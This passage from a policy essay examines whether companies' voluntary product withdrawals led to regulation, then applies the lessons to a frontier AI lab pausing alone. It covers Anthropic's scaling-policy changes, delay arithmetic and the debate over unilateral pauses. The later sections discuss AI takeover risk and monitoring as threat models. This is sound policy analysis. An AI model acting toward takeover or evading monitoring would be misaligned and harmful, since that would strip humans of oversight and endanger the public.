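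Rivals' ability to expand is a better guide to what happened before any law took effect. Convenience stores could easily serve smokers who had bought from CVS, DuPont could build its own PFOA plant, and importers could ship flavored disposables. The treaty's caps kept CFC producers from expanding, and 3M's PFOS rivals could expand only slowly.

When SC Johnson dropped an ingredient from its spray cans and Unilever dropped one from its face scrubs, competitors had the capacity to take their customers. The large competitors did the same, because shoppers were turning against those ingredients. The displacement formula doesn't fit these cases because it assumes that buyers want the product as much as before. If a company with a tenth of the market leaves, and its announcement puts off a tenth of all buyers, rivals have no extra sales to gain. CVS's announcement could not have reduced demand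 this way, since smokers already knew that cigarettes were dangerous.

### Substitutes and their owners

Matches, spray cans, face scrubs, CFCs and PFOS all had a substitute on sale or clearly on the way when governments restricted them. Most smokers had no comparable substitute, and neither did police who wanted to search a face database. Leaded gasoline is the exception, since alcohol and benzol blends were already on sale. But the companies denied that these blends were adequate, and a substitute helps a regulator only if the regulator knows about it and believes it works.

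Who owned the substitute mattered less. DuPont expected to profit from its substitute and supported worldwide limits, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. But nobody owned the ground nutshells and salt that replaced microbeads, and the microbead ban passed with almost no opposition. Diamond's patent on its substitute was an obstacle to a ban until the company gave it up.

### Legal power, lobbying and permanence

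Existing legal power made regulation faster, but it was neither necessary nor enough. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits on CFCs without negotiating a new treaty, and the Food and Drug Administration restricted flavored pods within two months of Juul's last withdrawal. No federal regulator could have stopped Ethyl's sales. But Congress passed new laws on matches and microbeads. California already had power over driverless cars, and used it against Cruise but not Waymo. 3M's exit from PFOS made the regulator's existing power more useful, because it allowed the regulator to issue new-use rules.

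Whether a company asked for a law made little difference to whether it got one. Diamond and DuPont supported limits and got them, but Microsoft and Amazon asked Congress for a law in 2020 and it still hasn't passed one. Regulators made rules for PFOS even though 3M hadn't asked for them.

The remaining sellers' attitude toward regulation seems more important. Large match manufacturers were willing to accept a uniform law, and the biggest makers of face scrubs had already set dates to stop using plastic. But the companies that sold facial recognition to police had strong reasons to oppose a ban.

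None of the temporary withdrawals (Ethyl's suspension, Amazon's moratorium, and the halts at Uber and Cruise) led to a rule holding competitors to the same limit. The withdrawals that did lead to such a rule were all permanent, at least in practice. But companies tend to leave for good when customers have a substitute to buy, so it's hard to separate the effect of permanence from the effect of the substitute. CVS permanently stopped selling cigarettes when there was no substitute for them, and its withdrawal had little effect on the cigarette market.

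### Regulation often came first

In several cases, regulation was under way before the company acted:

- Reformers had a match bill before Congress seven months before Diamond surrendered its patent.
- Governments signed the CFC treaty six months before DuPont's announcement.
- San Francisco banned tobacco sales in pharmacies six years before CVS stopped them, and banned its agencies' use of facial recognition a year before IBM's letter.
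- The Food and Drug Administration had threatened to remove flavored e-cigarettes before Juul withdrew any.
- Five European governments were preparing broad limits on PFAS before 3M's second exit.

Companies have a stronger claim to have prompted regulation of microbeads and PFOS. Unilever promised to phase out microbeads eighteen months before the first state ban, and 3M announced its exit from PFOS before the federal notice rules. But campaigners were already pressing Unilever, and regulators were already pressing 3M. It is fairer to credit most withdrawals with making a rule quicker, stricter or easier to pass than with starting the effort to regulate.

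### What investors make of recalls

Economists have studied product recalls much more than withdrawals. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, used event studies to estimate how recalls affect share prices. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a paper with the same title, reexamined Jarrell and Peltzman's data on cars. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, and Stephan (2018), in an undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, collected their own car data. More recently, Qi and Bovay, in *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, studied American meat and poultry companies.

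| Study | Recalls | Company's shares | Rivals' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 116 of cars, 1967–81 | −2.48% over 11 days | Fell |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 of cars, 1975–81 | −0.31%, not significant | No significant effect |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119 of cars, within 1967–83 | −0.72% over 2 days | Not tested |
| Stephan | 201 of cars, 1980–2016 | +0.3% over 11 days, not significant | Not tested |
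| Qi and Bovay | Meat and poultry, 2014–24 | −1.49% on average | Not reported |

Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost nearly seven times the direct cost of a recall, which would make the stock market a powerful deterrent. (The 2.48 percent figure comes from Stephan, who gives their sample as 63 recalls from 1975 to 1981, probably the later part of the 116.) But car recalls were frequent and often overlapped, so a fall in the shares after one could be due to another. When Hoffer and colleagues kept only recalls well separated in time, the effect nearly vanished.

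Marcus and Bromiley found a loss over the first two days, but by the eighth day the shares were almost back to normal. The recovery may be noise, since the shares had slipped again two days later. Of the four carmakers, only Chrysler had a statistically significant loss over the whole period, and it was close to bankruptcy for part of that time. Stephan left Chrysler out because its ownership kept changing, which may help explain why he found no effect.

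Almost 40 percent of the recalls that Marcus and Bromiley studied coincided with a rise in the company's share price, and on 56 percent of the announcement days the *Wall Street Journal* ran another story about the same company. One company's share price on one day, such as 3M's in 2000 or Anthropic's in 2026, is therefore very weak evidence of what investors thought of its decision.

Losses also depend on how serious the recall is. Qi and Bovay found losses of 2.47 percent by day 20 for large food recalls and 4 percent by day 30 for contamination, but no significant effect for small recalls or mislabeling. *Product Recall* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024), a review of marketing research, reports that most studies find a loss, with estimates from 0.24 to 17.36 percent, although one found a gain of about 6 percent. Nobody had yet combined the results in a meta-analysis.

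A recall usually surprises investors with bad news about faulty units, while withdrawing a product may end a risk they already knew about. Drug withdrawals are a closer comparison, although they also often follow reports of injuries. Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth Effect of Drug Withdrawals on Firms and Their Competitors*, found significant losses for shareholders. The losses were smaller when many companies withdrew the same type of drug and when substitutes were available.

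### When bad news spreads to rivals

Customers may treat one company's problem as a warning about the whole industry. In 2007 the US government announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, and most of the toys were recalled for lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) compared toy sales that Christmas with those of earlier years. Sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25 percent lower at manufacturers that had no recalls. Most of the recalled toys came from China, where much of the industry made its products, so parents had reason to worry about other brands. Congress passed a stricter product-safety law in 2008.

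The evidence on drugs is mixed. *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2008) looked at six classes of drugs and found stronger evidence that a withdrawal hurt the remaining drugs than that it helped them. But patients often switch drugs. *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, a dissertation, estimates that demand for a drug fell by 16.9 percent within two years of a change to its official label, but by only 4.7 percent after allowing for patients whose doctors moved them to another drug, so other drugs replaced about 72 percent of the lost demand. A label change is much milder than a withdrawal, since the original drug stays on sale.

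These results help explain why competitors sometimes follow a withdrawal and sometimes profit from it. SC Johnson used labels and advertisements to warn shoppers about an ingredient that its competitors also used. Cruise's accident and misleading reports mostly damaged Cruise. A withdrawal is more likely to hurt rivals' sales if customers learn something new from it about a hazard the rivals share.

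### How restraint can prevent a law

One theory predicts that voluntary action forestalls regulation, which is nearly the opposite of a withdrawal leading to a law. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, published in full in 2000, companies move first and restrain themselves just enough that consumers don't find it worth lobbying for a stricter rule.

Suppose a law would be worth $60 million to consumers but cost them $25 million to get passed. They would come out $35 million ahead, so they organize. Now suppose the companies first make voluntary cuts worth $35 million to consumers. A law would then add only $25 million, which no longer exceeds the cost of getting it passed. Consumers still come out $35 million ahead, but the companies make much smaller cuts than under the law, so more of the hazard remains.

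Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies reduced their releases in response. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies restrain themselves when threatened with regulation, but does not show that their restraint prevented any laws.

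One company usually can't prevent a law this way because it controls too little of the harm. In the example, if a company responsible for a fifth of the harm left the market and no rival replaced it, a law would still add $48 million in benefits. Ethyl was different because it controlled the whole market. Its suspension, followed by voluntary rules, fits the theory better than any other case, and federal limits on lead did not come for another half century.

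Congress banned microbeads, however, even though most of the large companies had already promised to stop using them, so a law would add less. The promises had also weakened the opposition, which made a law cheaper to pass. If the cost of passing a law in the example fell from $25 million to $10 million, lobbying would be worthwhile again despite the voluntary cuts. Restraint can therefore prevent a law or help it pass, depending on whether it weakens the campaigners or their opponents more.

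The absence of a law after voluntary action is not good evidence that the action prevented one. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models voluntary programs as weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. The federal program on PFOA looks similar. The Environmental Protection Agency had little practical power to ban the chemical, so the program probably did not prevent a ban.

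### Replacing a substance alone or together

*Replacement Decisions for Potentially Hazardous Substances* (Kraft, Erhun and colleagues, 2013) models a company whose product contains a substance that governments may later regulate. In the model, the company should always spend something on developing a replacement while that threat exists, but it should not always put the replacement on sale. DuPont behaved much like this when it dropped its research on CFC substitutes as the threat of regulation faded, and revived it when the threat returned. Competition can push companies to switch even when consumers are unlikely to care, and some then pay to replace a substance that governments never regulate.

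*Collaborate or Compete* (Kraft and Raz, 2017) adds a second manufacturer, with one selling an expensive version of the product and the other a cheap one. If they act separately, the expensive brand can use the safety scare to win customers and often charge more, which fits Unilever's early move on microbeads. The two companies may cooperate if sharing the work saves both money, much as the CFC producers shared the cost of safety tests, or if the cheaper brand can improve its position by bringing the other one in. Cooperation reduces consumers' exposure, but it can leave them worse off overall if the replacement is very expensive.

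Both models describe companies that replace an ingredient and keep the product, so they apply less to a company like CVS, which stopped selling the product altogether.

### Cases that never reach the record

Historians and journalists write about withdrawals that involved a famous company, a scandal or a new law. If a small manufacturer quietly drops a dangerous solvent and its customers buy it elsewhere, probably nobody records it. The recorded cases could therefore greatly exaggerate how often withdrawals lead to regulation. For example, if 10 of 100 withdrawals led to a law, and historians wrote about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 recorded cases would have led to a law. That is nearly half, compared with a true rate of 10 percent.

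There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the conditions. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 13 rows. The cases also aren't independent, because three of the rows are about 3M and DuPont played a part in several.

For most cases, nobody knows what would have happened if the company had stayed. Researchers had a comparison for CVS's exit and for PFOS in people's blood, but none exists for the match tax or the CFC treaty, each of which might have come just as soon without the company's move.

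Some conclusions hold even if the cases aren't representative. CVS's customers bought their cigarettes elsewhere, and DuPont built a plant to replace 3M's PFOA, so rivals that can expand do sometimes take the market. Congress's failure to act on facial recognition shows that prominent companies can withdraw, ask for a law and not get one. Withdrawals that lead to major laws are much more likely to be remembered, so the true success rate is probably below the table's rate of roughly one-half.

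The importance of a known, affordable substitute is less certain, but it is plausible because a substitute makes a ban cheaper for everyone who has to obey it. Permanent withdrawals also appear to have an advantage over temporary ones, but the evidence for this is weaker still. The comparison includes only a few temporary withdrawals, and most of the companies that made them had nothing safer to offer.

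## What a frontier AI lab could expect from pausing alone

If one leading AI lab stopped all its work today, more powerful models would probably still arrive at about the same time, because the lab's closest rival is roughly as capable. The lab could still make its own models safer, and its pause might persuade competitors or governments to act. AI safety researchers disagree sharply about whether those benefits are worth the risk of letting a less careful developer take the lead.

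### A simple model of the delay

A lab's lead, L, is the time by which it reaches a given capability before the next developer does. Suppose the leading lab stops all its work for a period T while its rivals carry on at the same speed. The lab then reaches each new level of capability T later than it would have. But its closest rival was only L behind, so the rival gets there first if L is shorter than T. The pause therefore delays the frontier, meaning the most capable model anyone has, by the smaller of the two:

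delay = min(T, L)

| Length of pause | Lead before the pause | Delay to the frontier | Lab's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | None | None | 6 weeks behind |
| 6 weeks | 3 months | 6 weeks | About 7 weeks ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |

Anthropic and OpenAI are closest to the first row. In November, Epoch AI found that their best public models were roughly tied, so if either company had stopped completely for six weeks, the other would have moved the frontier forward on schedule. The three-month lead is about the gap Raschka calculated in December between the best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download. So even if every closed-model developer stopped, open-weight developers could reach today's frontier in about three months.

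These gaps are between released models. A lab may have a much stronger model in-house, in which case its actual lead is longer than outsiders can see.

### When rivals speed up, slow down or follow

A pause may also change how fast rivals work. Suppose the leader is nine months away from a dangerous capability and its closest rival is twelve months away. If the leader pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, and the pause delays the capability by three months. If some of the leader's staff and customers move to the rival and make it 10 percent faster, the rival needs only 10.9 months, and the delay shrinks to 1.9 months. If the rival becomes a third faster, the delay disappears. Any greater speedup would make the capability arrive sooner than if the leader had never paused.

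A six-week pause is probably too short to cause losses on that scale. Customers have little reason to leave until a rival sells something better, and both companies kept selling their existing models during the 2026 pauses. A six-month pause would be much riskier because rivals could release several better models in that time.

Rivals may instead slow down if they depend on the leader. Some train their models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and some may steal its methods. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American labs would therefore slow Chinese ones too. If the rival in the example became 10 percent slower, it would need 13.3 months, and the delay would grow to 4.3 months. But if a lab pauses only training and keeps selling its existing models, rivals can still learn from those.

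Leads may also shrink as AI speeds up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a rival's progress also doubled in speed, a pause of about six weeks would use up a three-month lead.

Finally, rivals may follow. If they all stop for the same period, the delay is the full length of the pause. If the chance of this is q, the expected delay is:

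q × T + (1 − q) × min(T, L)

For a lab with no lead, the second term is zero, so the entire expected delay comes from the chance that others will follow. If that chance is 10 percent, a complete six-week halt produces an expected delay of about four days. No main rival appears to have matched the training halts of 2026, so 10 percent may be too high.

### How much time a partial pause gains

Neither company stopped all its research in 2026. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Because research continues, the postponed training run can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After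 X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stored-up progress an "algorithmic overhang".

A waiting period instead keeps a finished model out of AI research for a set time, which was 14 days in Anthropic's experiment and would be perhaps 60 to 90 days in the law Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. Their figures look quite different from Lifland's.

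| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
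| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The estimates differ mainly because Gould and Bostock measured the delay to a later milestone. Each new generation of models repeats the wait, so the total delay grows with the number of generations before the milestone. The two sets of estimates fit together well when ordered by milestone. The assumptions may also differ slightly. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small model improvement.

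In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström got a higher figure of 84 days by multiplying the 14-day wait by an assumed six more generations. He also assumed that no progress would happen during each wait, an assumption he called optimistic. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

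None of these waits would gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's estimates and those of Gould and Bostock aren't independent, since both rely on the same group's model, and Lifland stresses that his are medians of very wide ranges. A lab that waited alone could not delay the frontier by more than its lead, so a lab tied with a rival would lose most of the gain.

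### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a commitment that many people understood as a promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. In September 2023, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

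The pledge had an exception from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then invest heavily in arguing for US regulation.

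On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. The main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

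Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an accompanying announcement. It had expected to have clear evidence when a model crossed a threshold, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. A company acting alone might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

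Williams and Freund describe another problem with the pledge. It gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company might then have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

The displacement argument is strongest for a long pause by a lab with close rivals, but much weaker for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and still had one of the two best models in November. Anthropic itself announced a delay nine months after dropping the pledge, although nothing required it to.

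Before Anthropic dropped the pledge, its policy had influenced other companies and governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. These laws made a voluntary practice mandatory, but publishing a plan is a far smaller burden on a developer than pausing.

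### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, makes two commitments to delay conditional on what competitors are doing. Both apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

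If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But the commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The commitment closely follows the delay model, because Anthropic promises to wait only while waiting would slow progress at the frontier.

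The other commitment applies if *all* competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match them, and delay if it has to. A single competitor without such measures would release Anthropic from this commitment.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Since April the policy has also included a sentence saying that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

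These conditions may soon matter. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, comes close to the policy's test for a highly capable model. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy measures progress against the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. But even if a model met the test, the first commitment probably wouldn't apply, because Anthropic is tied with OpenAI.

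Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical of the change. They worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release unacceptably risky models, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk too high but justifies going ahead would get much less attention. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

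They became more positive after closer study, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would use an exception to escape. The new policy also requires regular risk reports that cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

### Should a lab stop even if others won't?

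In the fall of 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for a view spreading among people worried about AI. Its supporters, as he defined them, think that safety-minded companies must stop even if the race continues without them, and that safety-minded employees should quit.

Scott Alexander opposed a lab pausing alone now. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he considers a global pause the best outcome but doesn't expect one. If the race continues, he wants companies that care about safety to be ahead when AI becomes truly dangerous. They could then use their lead to work on safety and release their system just before a careless rival caught up. A lab can use each month of its lead only once, so on this view it should save its lead until a pause would do the most good.

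The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes a similar case in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that safety measures such as extra monitoring are expensive, and that companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so waiting seems less risky to him than to people who expect danger sooner. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

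Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that a company has to race to build such a lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argues that Alexander's plan is "functionally" the same as that of people who openly want to dominate the technology, because both sides speed up in the belief that they are the good guys. If everyone reasoned this way, he argues, everyone would be worse off. This objection is moral, but it also matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic are tied, so neither has a lead to save for later.

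Alexander has since stressed that he isn't against pausing. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked an unusually weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a lab stop all frontier training, and possibly smaller capabilities experiments, but resume if others don't follow. Its staff would move to alignment and to improving existing products, so the company would keep its people and income. The lab could define the pause to suit its teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

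Irving's version of a pause limits what the lab loses if nobody follows. But the lab would need to decide how long to wait and what would count as following, and he concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence. A rival might also wait for the lab to end its pause.

Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. His argument doesn't depend on the size of the company's lead, so the delay model can't be used to refute it. But someone who shares his goal might still oppose a lone halt if it led rivals to take more risks. Mowshowitz thinks extreme forms of stopping could do harm, but expects that reasonable ones would probably help on balance even if the race continued.

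Opinions on timing have also shifted. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Christiano is right about the timing, it makes little sense for a lab to save its lead for later, because little time remains.

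### Safety work and signals to governments

A pause can reduce the danger from the lab's own models even if the frontier doesn't slow down. Its researchers get more time to repair training environments, improve monitoring and study the current model before they build a stronger one. A hundred people working on this for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work. That is useful for specific repairs, but Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

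He therefore values a pause largely as a signal. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He then wants it to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

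One lab's pause would be a weaker signal to the Chinese government, which would know that other American labs were still working. It might persuade American officials more easily, because a company that gives up revenue and progress has presumably seen something that worries it, and its warning is harder to dismiss as marketing. But a company gives up too little in a few weeks to prove much, especially if it announces the pause after finishing its latest model.

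### Capping research instead of stopping it

Some researchers would rather limit the computing power that labs spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that a lab first log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The lab would then move computing power away from capabilities research. In their example, that research falls from 64 to 19 percent of the total, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

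They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. That is far longer than any of the waiting periods. They think this would most likely still not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more lasting. A lab that adopted the cap alone would again gain no more time than its lead.

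A cap has two advantages over a halt for a company acting alone. The company can sell some of the computing power the cap frees, if customers want it. Competitors can also verify what the company is doing, whereas OpenAI's rivals had to take its word in 2026. But safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because an experiment on safety can also teach researchers how to build a more capable model. A company might therefore label capabilities work as safety work.

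### How AI differs from the industrial cases

In the older cases, laws usually came after customers had an affordable substitute. A lab that pauses is more like CVS than Unilever, because no company can offer a safe product that does everything a more powerful future AI model would do. Customers can keep using today's models, but only until someone sells a better one.

The leading labs are also much more evenly matched than 3M and its small competitors in PFOS were. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a rival that already has the staff, the chips and a model of about the same quality.

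Each ton of CFCs did some damage, so any company that stopped production helped unless others replaced its output, whereas a single AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In a hypothetical case with three frontier labs, a careful one has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other two have a 3 percent chance each. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 6.9 percent. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 5.9 percent, even though the frontier moves just as fast. But if the other two become less careful without it, and their chances rise to 3.5 percent each, the total returns to about 6.9 percent.

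Much of the disagreement about pausing alone is about how one lab's choice affects the others. Anthropic expects careful labs to influence the others through their research and example, and fears losing that influence if it pauses. Its critics think it pushes the others to hurry by staying in the race. The 2026 pauses were too short to show which effect is larger.

Knowledge spreads in the chemical industry too, and DuPont replaced 3M's PFOA within two and a half years. It spreads much faster in AI, where nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Pausing before a dangerous capability exists is therefore more valuable than withdrawing it afterwards. A lab that stops releasing new models also gives followers less to copy, whereas Cruise's halt did nothing to slow Waymo.

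### The kind of pause likeliest to lead to a law

The record can't directly show which AI pause would lead to binding rules, so the conclusions below are inferences from a few cases, most of them about ordinary products.

The most likely candidate is a pause that permanently changes how the lab works. Even if nothing can replace a more powerful model, there can be safer ways to build one. A lab could stop a risky kind of training, develop a safer method, publish what resources it requires and permanently switch to it. Legislators would then have evidence that rivals could comply with a rule requiring the change, as regulators did when other companies had switched to cleaner products. OpenAI's figure of 20 percent more computing power for monitoring is useful evidence of this kind.

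Outsiders would also need to be able to check the change. A waiting period looks suitable because it depends mainly on dates. In annawang's version, a lab would file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor and use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. Legislators could start at 10 days and later raise the minimum to as much as 90. An audited limit on computing power could also work but would need more complicated definitions.

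The lab would improve its chances by asking for a specific law already under discussion, since most successful withdrawals helped an effort that others had started. Support from at least one close rival would matter more, as the microbead ban suggests. A law on AI would be much harder to pass if OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought it.

But voluntary agreement can also weaken the case for a law. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programs reduced demand for regulation when nearly every company joined. If all the leading labs adopted a 14-day wait, legislators might decide the problem was under control. The labs would then have to keep asking for a longer, binding wait.

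A complete and open-ended halt would be a much stronger warning and might shock legislators into acting. No company in the record abandoned its main business this way, so there is no good precedent. The halt would show legislators how worried the company was, but not what rule its competitors could accept. A lab that never resumed would also gradually lose the money and expertise that make others listen to it.

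A pause designed to lead to a law might therefore gain almost no time by itself. If two labs were tied, a 14-day wait at one would barely slow the frontier. Most of the pause's value would come from the chance that a law later made every lab wait longer.
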